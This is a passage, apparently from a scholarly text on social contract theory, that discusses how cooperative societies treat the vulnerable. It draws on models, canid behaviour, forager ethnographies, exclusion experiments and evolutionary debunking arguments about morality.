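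Trusting, unlike bargaining, doesn't require calculation or something to offer. Small children trust, and so do people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can also withdraw their trust when someone lets them down. Silvers and Francis exclude only people who cannot respond to others at all, such as those in the deepest comas. They extend the idea to some animals, using the philosopher George Pitcher's account of a feral dog that slowly came to trust people. The dog could not state a principle, but by approaching or retreating it taught Pitcher how he had to behave.

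Silvers and Francis also give the strong a reason to care about people who cannot bargain. Hume's farmers lose their harvests because neither will help first and then have to depend on the other, and many disabled people always have to depend on others in this way. If people see that their society keeps its commitments to members who cannot repay or punish anyone, they have good evidence that it will keep its commitments to them. They then cooperate more readily and need less enforcement. The strong benefit through this general trust, so the arrangement is a form of indirect reciprocity.

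Two American examples illustrate Silvers and Francis's point. In *Tennessee v. Lane* (2004), the plaintiffs could not get into the state's courtrooms, and officials had jailed one man who used a wheelchair when he failed to crawl back up the stairs after a recess. Sheltered workshops, set up to employ disabled people, paid much less than ordinary employers. According to one set of figures that Silvers and Francis cite, workers with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in ordinary jobs. The activist Jacobus tenBroek complained that the workshops destroyed trust in the country's professed democratic principles.

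The argument is weakest where it links the treatment of outsiders to trust among everyone else. Slaveholders in many societies extended credit and kept promises to one another while brutalising their slaves. They easily distinguished slaves from business partners, so mistreating slaves did not make them suspicious of their partners. If trust among the powerful can survive such cruelty, they do not need to treat everyone well to keep it.

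Silvers and Francis face the same difficulty over animals. They say that a man who whips his starving carthorse looks like someone to avoid in business, and that whether eating meat is just depends on how it affects trust among people and between people and animals. The horse's suffering then matters partly because it is evidence of how its owner might treat a customer. In *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, Beaudry raises this kind of objection to recent attempts to include people with severe intellectual disabilities in the contract. He argues that if these attempts give such people a firm moral status at all, they make it derivative or contingent.

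### Vanderschraaf's model

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to answer the objection while still appealing to self-interest. He calls people vulnerable if they cannot add to the gains from cooperation by their own efforts. He argues that a mutual-advantage society can share its gains with them, contrary to his critics' assumption that only contributors will receive a share. If people who need one another will punish anyone who neglects the vulnerable, each of them has a selfish reason to help.

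A simplified version with invented figures shows how this could work. Able members of a society can give help and sometimes need it, while vulnerable members can only receive it. In each round, every able member meets one person in need and can give up 2 units of benefit to provide that person with 5. In one of every five meetings, the person in need is vulnerable.

The rule is to help anyone in good standing. An able member who refuses to do so permanently loses her own good standing. Vulnerable people always keep theirs because they are never in a position to refuse. If everyone follows the rule, each able member gives up 2 units a round by helping. Help is worth 5 units to the person who receives it, and four-fifths of all help goes to able members, so each of them receives 0.8 × 5 = 4 units a round on average, for a net gain of 2.

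Now suppose she meets a vulnerable man and thinks of walking past. He can do nothing to her. But others learn of it, and from the next round nobody helps her. She saves 2 today and gives up a net gain of 2 in every later round. If δ is again the weight she gives to a benefit one round ahead, those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so she does at least as well by helping when δ is one half or more. In general, if *v* is the share of requests that come from vulnerable people, she has reason to help when

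δ(1 − *v*)*b* ≥ *c*.

The others also need a reason to punish her. In this game they have one, because refusing her saves each of them 2 and does not count against them under the rule. Fehr and Gächter's players, by contrast, had to pay to punish.

| Share of requests from vulnerable people | Net gain per round to an able member | δ must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.4 |
| One in five | 2 | 0.5 |
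| Two in five | 1 | 0.67 |
| Three in five | 0 | no value below 1 is enough |

The vulnerable need no leverage over anybody, but each able member must need help that the others can withhold. The able members must also find out when someone neglects the vulnerable and agree to treat it as a breach. Suppose one able member is so rich that other people's help is worth only 2 to him. He would receive help worth 1.6 a round on average and spend 2, so he would do better to leave the scheme, and the others could not deter him by refusing to help.

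Even where all the able members do need one another, they might settle on a different rule. If they helped only each other, each would gain 3 in four rounds out of five, or 2.4 on average instead of 2. The same threat of exclusion could sustain that rule, or even a rule against feeding the vulnerable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* therefore separates the charge that a mutual-advantage society cannot protect the vulnerable from the charge that it might not. Vanderschraaf's model answers the first charge, because one possible case refutes a claim of impossibility, but it does not answer the second.

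In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden, who proposed the rule about refusing help to people with bad records, accepts that helping the vulnerable can become a stable convention but denies that the convention is mutually advantageous. On the figures above, each able member gets 0.4 less a round than under a rule that leaves the vulnerable out. Sugden concludes that by Hume's standards the convention creates duties of humanity but not of justice. Vanderschraaf could answer that everyone still does better than with no cooperation, which would leave the able with nothing. Both comparisons are correct, so the disagreement is over which alternative a rule must improve on to count as mutually advantageous.

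Some contractarians appeal to insurance instead. Silvers and Francis report the argument that prudent people will provide for disability because they or someone they love may become disabled. This gives an able person a reason to prefer the rule that leaves her 0.4 a round worse off, if she thinks the protection is worth the loss. It gives her less reason to provide for people whose condition she knows she will never have, and no reason to provide for animals.

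Vanderschraaf suggests that once a society stops asking for contributions, it might also extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. In the same way, villagers who needed one another could protect stray dogs by shunning anyone who hurt them.

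## Exclusion among canids, foragers and experimental subjects

In Vanderschraaf's model, able members look after the vulnerable because the others would stop helping anyone who did not. Most versions of the mutual-advantage account depend on some such threat, but a model cannot show whether real groups make these threats or whether the threats change behavior. Biologists have looked for them among coyotes and wolves, and anthropologists have looked among foragers. Economists have tested them in experiments with students playing for small sums of money.

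### Fair play

The biologist Marc Bekoff has spent much of his career watching dogs, wolves and coyotes play, often going through video frame by frame. In *Wild Justice and Fair Play* (2004), he argues that young canids learn rules of conduct in play and that these rules are an early form of morality. He defines unfairness as behaviour that violates what an animal has come to expect of its partner. He admits that he cannot know whether the animals have a sense of right and wrong or only act as if they did.

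Play needs rules because its moves come from more dangerous activities. A dog that bites another's neck and shakes its head from side to side might be playing or attacking. To reduce the confusion, canids perform a play bow, crouching on their forelegs with their hindquarters in the air. Bekoff found that young canids often bow just before or just after a head-shaking bite, when a partner could most easily mistake play for an attack. According to Bekoff's magazine article *The Ethical Dog*, when a canid bows and then growls, bares its teeth or bites, its partner submits or backs away only about 15 per cent of the time.

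Stronger animals also hold back during play, which Bekoff calls self-handicapping. Young coyotes have thin fur, so a hard bite makes the partner squeal and can end the game. A dominant wolf may roll onto its back for a subordinate, which it would not do in a real fight.

The weaker animal has some leverage here because it can stop playing. A strong wolf may be able to take a weak one's food, but it can't make it play. Play is therefore an easy case for the mutual-advantage account, since the strong animal wants something it can get only from a willing partner.

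Bekoff says that canids avoid partners who bow and then attack. He retells an observation Alexandra Horowitz made while studying dogs on a beach in San Diego. A dog she called Up-ears interrupted a game between two others, Blackie and Roxy, and was soon chased off. When Up-ears came back, the pair stopped and looked towards a distant sound. Up-ears ran off in that direction, and Blackie and Roxy immediately resumed their game.

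The evidence for this account is thin. Bekoff describes his data on coyote cheats as limited personal observations, and he can remember only a few deceptive signals in thousands of play sequences. Cheating would be rare if exclusion deterred it, but that rarity leaves few cheats to study. No one knows whether canids choose partners after watching how they treat others, so these observations could at most support direct reciprocity, not reputation.

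Bekoff also worked with the biologist Lee Dugatkin on a model in which an animal can play fair or unfair at each of two stages of its development. Of the four possible strategies, only playing fair at both stages could resist invasion by the others, and it did not do so under all conditions. Under some, no strategy could, and all four coexisted.

### The coyotes of Grand Teton

In *Wild Justice*, Bekoff and Pierce (2009) connect fair play with survival. Young coyotes that play little, because others avoid them or because they avoid others, form weaker bonds with their group and are more likely to leave it. They describe a seven-year study in Grand Teton National Park, Wyoming, in which more than 55 per cent of the yearlings that drifted away from their group died, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those that stayed. Bekoff and Pierce say they are "not sure" whether play was the cause.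 Nobody could collect the necessary detail in the field, and the evidence that unfair players spend more time alone comes from captive coyotes.

The percentages come from very few animals. *Social Ecology and Behavior of Coyotes* (Bekoff and Wells, 1986) reports that of the 16 yearlings of known origin that left, at least nine died soon afterwards. Of five radio-collared juveniles that stayed, one died in its first year. On these counts, those that left were about 2.8 times as likely to die, although *The Ethical Dog* puts it at "up to four times". Even if leaving made no difference and the ten deaths fell at random among the 21 animals, there would be about an 18 per cent chance of one or none among the five that stayed.

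The real difference could also be larger than it looks, because Bekoff and Wells learned of a leaver's death only if someone found the carcass or sent back the collar. The nine deaths they recorded are therefore a minimum. They also cite a study in Texas in which 42 per cent of male transients and 66 per cent of female transients died, compared with 26 per cent of resident males and 7 per cent of resident females. So coyotes quite likely do worse outside a group.

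Winter food explains much of why young coyotes left, and unfair play is a much less likely cause. Where elk carcasses lay close together and a pack could defend them, 16 of the main pack's 28 young left in their first year. Where carcasses were scarce and scattered, coyotes lived in pairs or alone. All the young of one resident pair there left before they were about ten months old, and it is very unlikely that all of them had played unfairly.

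In Yellowstone, the coyotes that left were mostly low-ranking animals that spent little time with the rest of the pack and got little from carcasses in winter. A low-ranking pup might both play less and eat less, so even a strong correlation between poor play and early death would not show that one caused the other. The coyotes also usually left gradually, over several weeks, which looks more like young animals leaving on their own than a group expelling rule-breakers.

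### Wolves and their relatives

Young canids also leave home to breed. Usually only one pair in a coyote pack has pups. The wildlife biologist David Mech wrote in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (1999) that most wolves leave their parents at one or two years old and try to find a mate. He knew of no wolf that left permanently, lived long enough and failed to breed. A young animal may therefore have good reason to risk leaving even if its group would gladly keep it.

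A wild wolf pack is usually two parents and their offspring from the last one to three years. Mech watched wild wolves on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic for 13 summers, sometimes from a metre away, and never saw a contest for dominance. The idea that an "alpha" pair keeps rivals in check came largely from captive wolves, often unrelated animals that people had put together. Mech compares drawing conclusions about wild packs from these groups with studying human families in refugee camps.

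Kinship can explain much of what such a pack does. Parents and offspring have a relatedness of one half, so Hamilton's rule predicts a good deal of feeding and guarding without any threat of exclusion. Pups defer to their parents because they are young. Robert Solomon is mostly describing a family when, in a passage that Bekoff and Pierce quote, he presents the wolf pack as a model of justice among its members.

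Bekoff and Wells doubt that kinship alone explains why coyotes help each other. One male in their study, B21, stayed with his pack and helped other members. In 1982 he mated with a female who had joined from outside, and two coyotes he had previously helped assisted him with the pups. But B21 also belonged to the family, so it is hard to separate reciprocity from kinship in his case.

Exclusion does seem to matter in wolf packs with several breeding females. *Leadership Behavior in Relation to Dominance and Reproductive Status in Gray Wolves* concludes that the lower-ranking ones stay at the discretion of the dominant female. But exclusion can restrain a bully only if the weak can exclude the strong, and here it is the dominant female who can exclude the others.

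### Foragers against bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks human foragers managed this. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he describes a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which ordinary members of a band jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. His evidence comes from other people's ethnographies, and his 1993 article drew on reports from 48 small-scale societies.

The penalties usually begin with talk. The anthropologist Richard Lee lived among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari, and learned that they deliberately belittle a successful hunter's kill. One man told him that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so they call his meat worthless to keep him gentle. If ridicule fails, people ignore the hunter's orders. They may then stop speaking to him, move camp without him or send him away.

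Colin Turnbull described a threat of this kind in *The Forest People* (1961). He lived with the Mbuti of the Congo forest, who hunt by driving game into a line of nets. A man called Cephu secretly put his own net in front of everyone else's and caught the animals first. The others found out and abused him in front of the whole camp. Cephu protested that he was a chief with a band of his own. They replied that he could go and be a chief somewhere else. His families were too few for an effective net hunt on their own, so he apologised and handed over his meat.

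Cephu was more a cheat than a bully, but his case meets all the conditions the account relies on. He needed the others in order to hunt, they found out what he had done, exclusion would have hurt him, and he could not force them to keep him.

Boehm treats the killing of a violent man as the last resort of a group that cannot otherwise stop him. Lee recorded the killing of a Ju/'hoansi man named /Twi, who had killed at least two people. The community ambushed him, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Because so many people took part, /Twi's relatives could not single out one killer for revenge.

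He mainly argues that weaker people can together restrain a man whom none of them could face alone. Suppose a bully takes 2 units of meat a week from each of ten others. Anyone who confronts him alone risks injury and loses the equivalent of 50 units on average. If all ten confront him together, the average loss might be 1 unit each, which they recover within a week. A woman who stays behind while the other nine go does slightly better still, so the free-rider problem remains, but it is far smaller. The others can also criticise her with almost no risk or effort.

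Hobbes said that the weakest man can kill the strongest by a plot or an alliance, and Boehm supplies cases. Boehm also thinks that hunting weapons made alliances more effective, since a poisoned arrow works on a strong man as well as on a weak one. All this depends on the bully sleeping in the same camp as his victims, within their reach, and being weaker than the rest of the group combined.

Boehm also argues that foragers lived like this for thousands of generations, and that people who could control their aggression left more descendants. This would help explain why humans have a conscience. It is a reasonable guess, but recent foragers may not resemble ancient ones, and ethnographers do not always record how a band treats its bullies.

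Polly Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) gives a better idea of day-to-day enforcement. She analysed 308 conversations from the 1970s and 1990s in which people dealt with one another's conduct. They criticised far more often than they praised. Much of the criticism came as jokes and mockery, or from several people at once, so no one critic risked much. Violence was uncommon. Critics generally wanted to correct the offender's behaviour without losing a familiar and useful member of the camp.

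This supports the explanatory claim fairly well, since the Ju/'hoansi put real effort into enforcing the rules of sharing. But it also shows that exclusion is limited as a threat, because people who need an offender's company and help will hesitate to send him away.

### Paying to punish

Economists can remove the threat of punishment in a laboratory to see what happens, which anthropologists cannot do in a camp. In a public goods game, each player gains by contributing nothing, but everyone gains if all contribute. Players in Fehr and Gächter's earlier games of this kind may have punished others to make them better partners. For *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed that reason by placing 240 students in groups of four and changing the groups after every round. A player could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member of her group, whom she would not meet again.

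About 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent contributed everything they had, while in the last round without it, 59 per cent contributed nothing. Fehr and Gächter think the punishers acted from anger, and that free riders gave more because they expected that anger.

However, every fine leaves both the punisher and the punished with less money. In several such experiments, players contributed more but earned little or no more. The balance improves in longer games. When Gächter and two colleagues ran the game for 50 rounds in 2008, the gains from cooperation clearly exceeded the losses from fines, partly because players seldom had to impose fines by the later rounds.

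### Voting people out

In *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) replaced fines with expulsion. They recruited 128 students at Brown University and put them in groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, a player received 10 experimental dollars and decided how many to put into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund paid 0.2 dollars to each member of the group. If all 16 gave everything, each earned 32 dollars that period. If nobody gave anything, each earned 10. A lone free rider among 15 full contributors earned 40.

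In some games the players saw what each person had given and could then vote to expel anyone. If at least half voted against a player, he moved permanently to a second group, where he received only 5 experimental dollars a period. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar, about one real cent. There was no vote after the last period.

| Game | Share contributed in period 1 | Later periods |
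|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in period 3, 8% in period 15 |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | Nearly 98% in period 12 |
| Expulsion, first of two such games | 87% | 90 to 94% until period 14 |
| Expulsion, second of two such games | 95% | 100% in periods 10 to 13 |

The players needed few expulsions to achieve this. On average they expelled somewhat more than three of the 16 in the first kind of expulsion game, and only one or two in a game that followed another expulsion game. A player who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, usually gave more in the next period. Average earnings rose even when Cinyabuguma and colleagues included the expelled players.

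The threat worked because a player stood to lose more from expulsion than he could gain by giving nothing. While everyone else cooperates, a player who gives nothing earns 8 more than if he had contributed that period. If the others expel him, he earns about 5 in each later period instead of 32, a loss of about 27 per period. Even if only one more period of full cooperation is to come, he does better to contribute if he thinks his chance of expulsion is above about 30 per cent.

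In period 15, when nobody could expel anyone, contributions collapsed. In other experiments, players who had talked beforehand or had chosen their own partners reached similar levels of cooperation and reduced their contributions much less at the end. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that relying on threats kept their players from developing trust. Most of these students had evidently not become constrained maximisers in Gauthier's sense, although a constrained maximiser would also have given nothing in period 15 if she expected the others to stop contributing.

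Players who had contributed less were more likely to vote to expel low contributors, though the link was weaker among players who avoided expulsion. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that people who contribute only because they have to will not tolerate others getting away with less.

Later experiments had similar results. Frank Maier-Rigaud, Peter Martinsson and Gianandrea Staffiero found in 2010 that the power to ostracise raised both contributions and average earnings, although the groups became smaller. In *Voting on the Threat of Exclusion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2020), Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues let groups decide whether to have such a power. Many groups chose it, even when it reduced everyone's starting money, and support grew as they played. People who voted for it contributed more than those who voted against, but only in groups that adopted it.

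Who controls membership also matters. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which players could join any group they liked. Cooperative players could leave a group that had free riders in it, but they had no way to stop the free riders from following them, and little cooperation survived.

### Why selfish players might expel a cheat

Expelling someone can leave the remaining members worse off, so a threat to do it may not be believable. The players whom the Brown groups expelled had still been giving an average of 2.8 dollars a period just before they left. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate that each expulsion cost every remaining member about 2.8 dollars in future income.

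David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen had already addressed this problem in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989). In a game with a known end, selfish players all defect in the last round, so the others lose nothing by expelling a member before that round. If membership is still worth something to him, the threat of expulsion gives him a reason to cooperate in earlier rounds.

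By this argument, purely selfish players in the Brown game could cooperate for 13 of the 15 periods if votes were free. They would contribute nothing in period 15, when a member earns 10 and an outcast earns 5. Expulsion after period 14 would therefore cost a cheat only 5, less than the 8 he gains by cheating, so they would also cheat in period 14. Expulsion after period 13 would cost him 5 in each of the last two periods, a total of 10, which is more than the 8 he gains. The others would lose nothing by voting to expel him, because he would have contributed nothing in those two periods.

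For the earlier periods, the others need another reason to expel a cheat, because he might have contributed later. They have one if they all expect cooperation to break down once the group lets a cheat stay. The argument also assumes that people will vote for the last expulsions even though they have nothing to gain from them. They have no reason to refuse, but that is a weak basis for the argument.

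Charging even a quarter of a dollar for a vote removes the threat of expulsion, because no selfish player would pay for an expulsion that brings her nothing. Nobody then fears expulsion after period 13, so cooperation fails in that period too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so players who knew one another to be selfish should have contributed nothing throughout.

The students paid to vote and contributed almost everything. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some of them wanted to punish free riders for its own sake, or at least that enough players believed others did. This is a difficulty for the motivational claim, because a selfish student had good reason to contribute only because she expected some of the others to be less calculating. Trivers's moralistic anger would be enough to motivate those others.

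### Punishing the wrong people

People do not direct their anger only at free riders. Cinyabuguma and colleagues calculated that between a fifth and a third of the fines in earlier experiments, including Fehr and Gächter's, were imposed on the highest contributors in the group. The people imposing these fines were often taking revenge for earlier ones.

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game with students in 16 cities. Players in Boston and Copenhagen rarely punished anyone who gave more than they did, while players in Athens and Muscat punished generous players about as readily as free riders. With punishment available, contributions averaged about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Punishing generous players was more common where people had less confidence in the rule of law and disapproved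 less of acts such as tax evasion. A 2013 meta-analysis of 83 studies in 18 societies, by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange, found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people trust one another more.

Majority voting gives high contributors some protection from expulsion. In the Brown experiment, about 18 per cent of votes went against players who had given more than average, but no group expelled a high contributor. Spiteful players never made up half of a group. Voting will not protect a member when half the group is spiteful, or when most of the group dislikes him for reasons unrelated to his contributions.

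The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a different doubt in a 2012 article, *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* He accepts that people will pay to punish in a laboratory but denies that this explains how cooperation survives outside it. The foragers in the ethnographies mostly use gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand little of the punisher, and they impose harsher punishments as a group. Few act like a student in an experiment who spends her own money to fine a stranger. In 2011 Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd described a partial exception among the Turkana of East Africa, whose warriors beat men who behave like cowards on cattle raids. But the community decides on the beating, and several men carry it out.

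Guala's criticism weakens the expulsion experiments less, because their players also acted as a group and each voter paid about a cent. But a student voted out at Brown lost a few dollars and stayed anonymous, while an expelled forager might lose the only people he knows. Boehm's material is better evidence of how much exclusion matters, and the experiments are better evidence that the threat itself changes behavior.

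Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out that ostracism, like the retaliation in the folk theorem, can enforce inefficient rules as well as efficient ones. A group can also punish an innocent person. Sorcery is one of the most common reasons for execution in the foraging societies that Boehm surveyed. People in those bands cooperated to kill someone they sincerely thought was dangerous, but if sorcery does not work, that person had not done what they accused him of.

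Exclusion hurts whether or not the person deserves it. In Cyberball, a computer game that the psychologist Kipling Williams designed, two other players stop throwing the ball to the subject for no reason. A 2015 meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies found that exclusion had a large immediate effect on people's mood and sense of belonging. An excluded person therefore can't tell from the pain alone whether he has done anything wrong, and the group can't use his pain to check its judgement.

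In the 1960s, the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, a small Inuit group who strongly disapprove of anger. Visiting sportsmen borrowed one of the group's two good canoes, damaged it, and then asked for the other. Briggs lost her temper with them on her hosts' behalf. For about three months afterwards, the Utku were polite to her but mostly left her alone. They became friendly again after an Inuit acquaintance of hers wrote to them explaining that she had been trying to protect them.

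## Whether an evolutionary explanation justifies moral rules

The Utku mostly avoided Jean Briggs, but did not fine her or drive her out. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue that people have a sense of fairness because their ancestors could likewise avoid anyone who was a poor partner.

A program in Axelrod's tournaments had to keep playing an opponent that cheated, so it could only retaliate. Animals can often leave a partner that cheats. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger reef fish but sometimes cheat by eating their mucus. The larger fish may then swim to another cleaner, and it can do so without caring whether the cheat suffers.

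The folk theorem shows that repeated dealings can sustain very unfair terms. Being able to choose partners helps with this problem. Suppose two foragers can collect 10 units of honey together, while each would get 1 alone. If nobody else is around, the stronger can demand 8, because the weaker does better with 2 than with 1. But if the camp is full of people who would split the honey equally, and finding one of them uses up half a unit, the weaker forager will refuse anything below 4.5. This holds even though one forager is stronger, as long as both have equally good prospects elsewhere.

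Baumard and colleagues predict that rewards will also increase with effort and talent. Someone who contributes three times as much should get three times the benefit, since he could otherwise take three smaller roles in other ventures. A gifted hunter should get more because other hunting parties would welcome her.

Some evidence suggests that people do choose partners like this. Among the Chenchu of India, a man who had made himself unpopular could usually move to two or three other groups, but eventually there might be none that would keep him. Partner choice does not explain all of fairness, however. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, replies that people characteristically set merit aside to help those in need. The theory also assumes that the weaker party can leave, but a slave whose master will catch him cannot leave for a better offer.

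### Joint commitment and a survey of 60 societies

The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on people's need for one another. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he suggests that by about 400,000 years ago early humans could no longer feed themselves without foraging together. Each had reason to care about a partner's health, because he would need that partner again. Partners also made joint commitments. If two of them set out after an antelope and one wandered off to pick berries, the other could complain that he had let them both down. Because the partners could have swapped roles, they came to see each other as equally deserving. Much later, as groups grew and competed, people began to treat the rules of their own culture as binding on every member.

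Tomasello adds an account of why breaking an agreement feels like wronging someone and not merely like a bad move. In a 2011 experiment by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues, pairs of three-year-olds pulled ropes together to bring toys within reach, and one child ended up with three toys and the other with one. The luckier child usually handed one over, but did so much less often when the children had not worked together. Chimpanzees showed no such difference. These results fit Tomasello's theory but are poor evidence about what happened 400,000 years ago.

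Kuipers's evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperative behaviour came from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), a survey of 60 societies by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They used game theory to derive the seven kinds of behaviour they looked for: helping kin, loyalty to the group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, fairness and respect for property. For example, rivals who want the same thing can avoid a fight by dividing it, by respecting whoever had it first, or by having the weaker give way.

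Curry and colleagues recorded whether each relevant passage in the ethnographies presented cooperative behaviour as good or bad, and 961 of 962 presented it as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

Curry and colleagues looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and counted how people judged them. They did not count moral rules that fit none of the seven, so the survey cannot show how much of morality is cooperative. Deference, one of the seven, is also an odd inclusion. When a weak man gives way to a strong one, both avoid a fight, so this counts as cooperation even if the strong man takes everything.

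### Do people approximate a bargain?

Evolutionary theories do not explain how a person decides what is right in a particular case. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose in *Resource-rational contractualism* that people approximate the agreement everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate.

Their main model of such an agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the division that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible. Suppose two people share 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first gets *x* tokens, the product is

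*x* × 2(10 − *x*),

which is largest when *x* is 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second $10. Giving every token to the second would produce $20 in total, but the first would have no reason to agree.

Real negotiation takes time, so Levine and colleagues think people use shortcuts, either imagining what the others would accept or relying on precedents and general rules. This explains some exceptions quite well. Most people let a customer who was given the wrong coffee go back to the front of the queue, because that customer has already waited, but not one who is merely in a hurry and wants to avoid waiting.

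More than two dozen commentaries appeared with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The most damaging may be *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, in which Malter and Metcalfe asked people to judge two bargaining outcomes of the kind that Nash's theory recommends. Over 80 per cent of participants called one of them immoral, and that was also the most common answer for the other. Two scenarios cannot refute a theory this broad, but they show that an outcome can be a rational bargain without seeming right.

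Levine and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accept that bargaining theory predicts a desperate worker will agree to miserable pay, and that many people still condemn the deal. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, attribute the difficulty to conflating contractarianism with contractualism, and argue that explaining judgements about unequal parties requires standards of fairness beyond strategic self-interest. This seems right. Scanlon's test would let the worker object to the terms, but it already contains a moral standard, so a psychologist who adopts the test cannot claim to explain that standard by bargaining.

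Other critics question where the theory starts. In *The third axis*, Kuhlmeier and Dunfield point out that people must find reliable partners before an agreement is worth much, which is the problem Baumard and colleagues began with. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with a consequentialist alternative. They argue that people who wanted the best overall results would also need shortcuts, so using shortcuts does not show that people are approximating a bargain. In their reply to the commentaries, Levine and colleagues revise parts of the theory and say that the exchange clarified its limits.

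### Purity and animals

In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia about a family that ate its dog after a car killed it. Many of the poorer participants condemned the family even though they thought the meal had harmed nobody. Their condemnation does not seem to solve any cooperation problem.

Baumard and colleagues reply that purity and piety have little to do with a person's value as a partner, and that these virtues may have evolved for separate reasons. Levine and colleagues also exclude the condemnation of certain foods from their theory. In answering this way, both groups give up the claim that morality as a whole consists of terms of cooperation.

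In 2023, Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard offered a bolder reply, arguing that people condemn drunkenness, gluttony and casual sex because they think these habits weaken self-control, and a person without self-control is a risky partner. This explanation is plausible for drunkenness but much less so for a ban on pork. One could add that keeping an awkward food rule proves loyalty to the group. But if the theory allows enough indirect links to cooperation, almost any rule can count as cooperative, and the theory predicts very little.

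Duties to animals are a harder case because breaking them does have a victim, and the victim cannot bargain. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary moral judgements of this kind their theory cannot easily explain. Levine and colleagues suggest two ways in which concern might spread beyond the people one bargains with. A shopkeeper who is polite to regular customers may, out of habit, be polite to a tourist he will never see again. People may also treat the powerless well to impress others who are choosing partners. Either could explain why someone feeds a stray dog without establishing whether she owes the dog anything.

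### Altruism and war

Hostility to outsiders raises a different problem, which is that cooperation may explain it well. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated groups whose members inherit two traits. Each person is either altruistic or selfish towards the group, and either tolerant or hostile ("parochial") towards outsiders. Altruists give something up to benefit their group. Only tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with other groups. People who are both altruistic and parochial fight in wars and may die, but a group with more of them is more likely to win, and the winners' children replace some of the losers.

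Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. A tolerant altruist helps selfish neighbours to her own disadvantage, and a selfish parochial person loses the benefits of trade without fighting for anyone. Together, the two traits can spread by helping groups win wars.

For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 adults, with 60 fighters in the first and 20 in the second, and that fighters have 10 per cent fewer children than other members of their own group. In peacetime each group raises 100 children. If the first group wins a war against the second, it raises 150 and the second raises only 50.

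| Share of fighters | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the adults | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Among the children, after peace | 57% | 18% | 38% |
| Among the children, after war | 57% | 18% | 48% |

Fighters do worse than non-fighters within each group, yet they make up a larger share of the whole population after the war than before. This example puts numbers to Darwin's suggestion about loyal tribes, and it works only if wars are frequent and decisive enough to outweigh the fighters' losses within groups. Researchers disagree about whether prehistoric wars were frequent and decisive enough. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, populations tended to become either warlike and generous at home or peaceful and selfish. The model shows only that kindness within groups could have evolved together with killing between them.

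### From "it paid" to "I ought"

Suppose that something like this did happen, and that a member of the hill band reasons as follows:

1. My ancestors left more descendants because they shared with one another and raided the valley.
2. So sharing and raiding are good for me.
3. So I ought to share and to raid.

What made his ancestors successful may not be good for him. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants on average, in conditions that may no longer exist. He may not want descendants, the valley may now have better weapons, and a fighter could die young in a war that benefits his cousins' children.

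Even if raiding is good for a member of the hill band, it doesn't follow that he ought to do it. The people of the valley lose their food, and the hill band's profit gives them no reason to accept that. To conclude that he ought to raid, he needs a further premise, such as "I ought to do whatever made my ancestors successful", which hardly anyone would accept after seeing what it permits. He could choose a better one, such as "people ought to keep rules that let everybody live in peace", but that would support sharing and rule out the raids. The justification would then come from the premise, and evolution would only help to explain why he finds sharing easy.

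The reverse inference is no safer. Sharing does not become wrong because it once helped a band to win wars.

### Debunking arguments

Some philosophers think evolution does threaten moral beliefs in a subtler way. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) addresses moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and Street asks realists how that influence relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolved values to be correct. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should look after their children had more surviving children, whether or not they were right.

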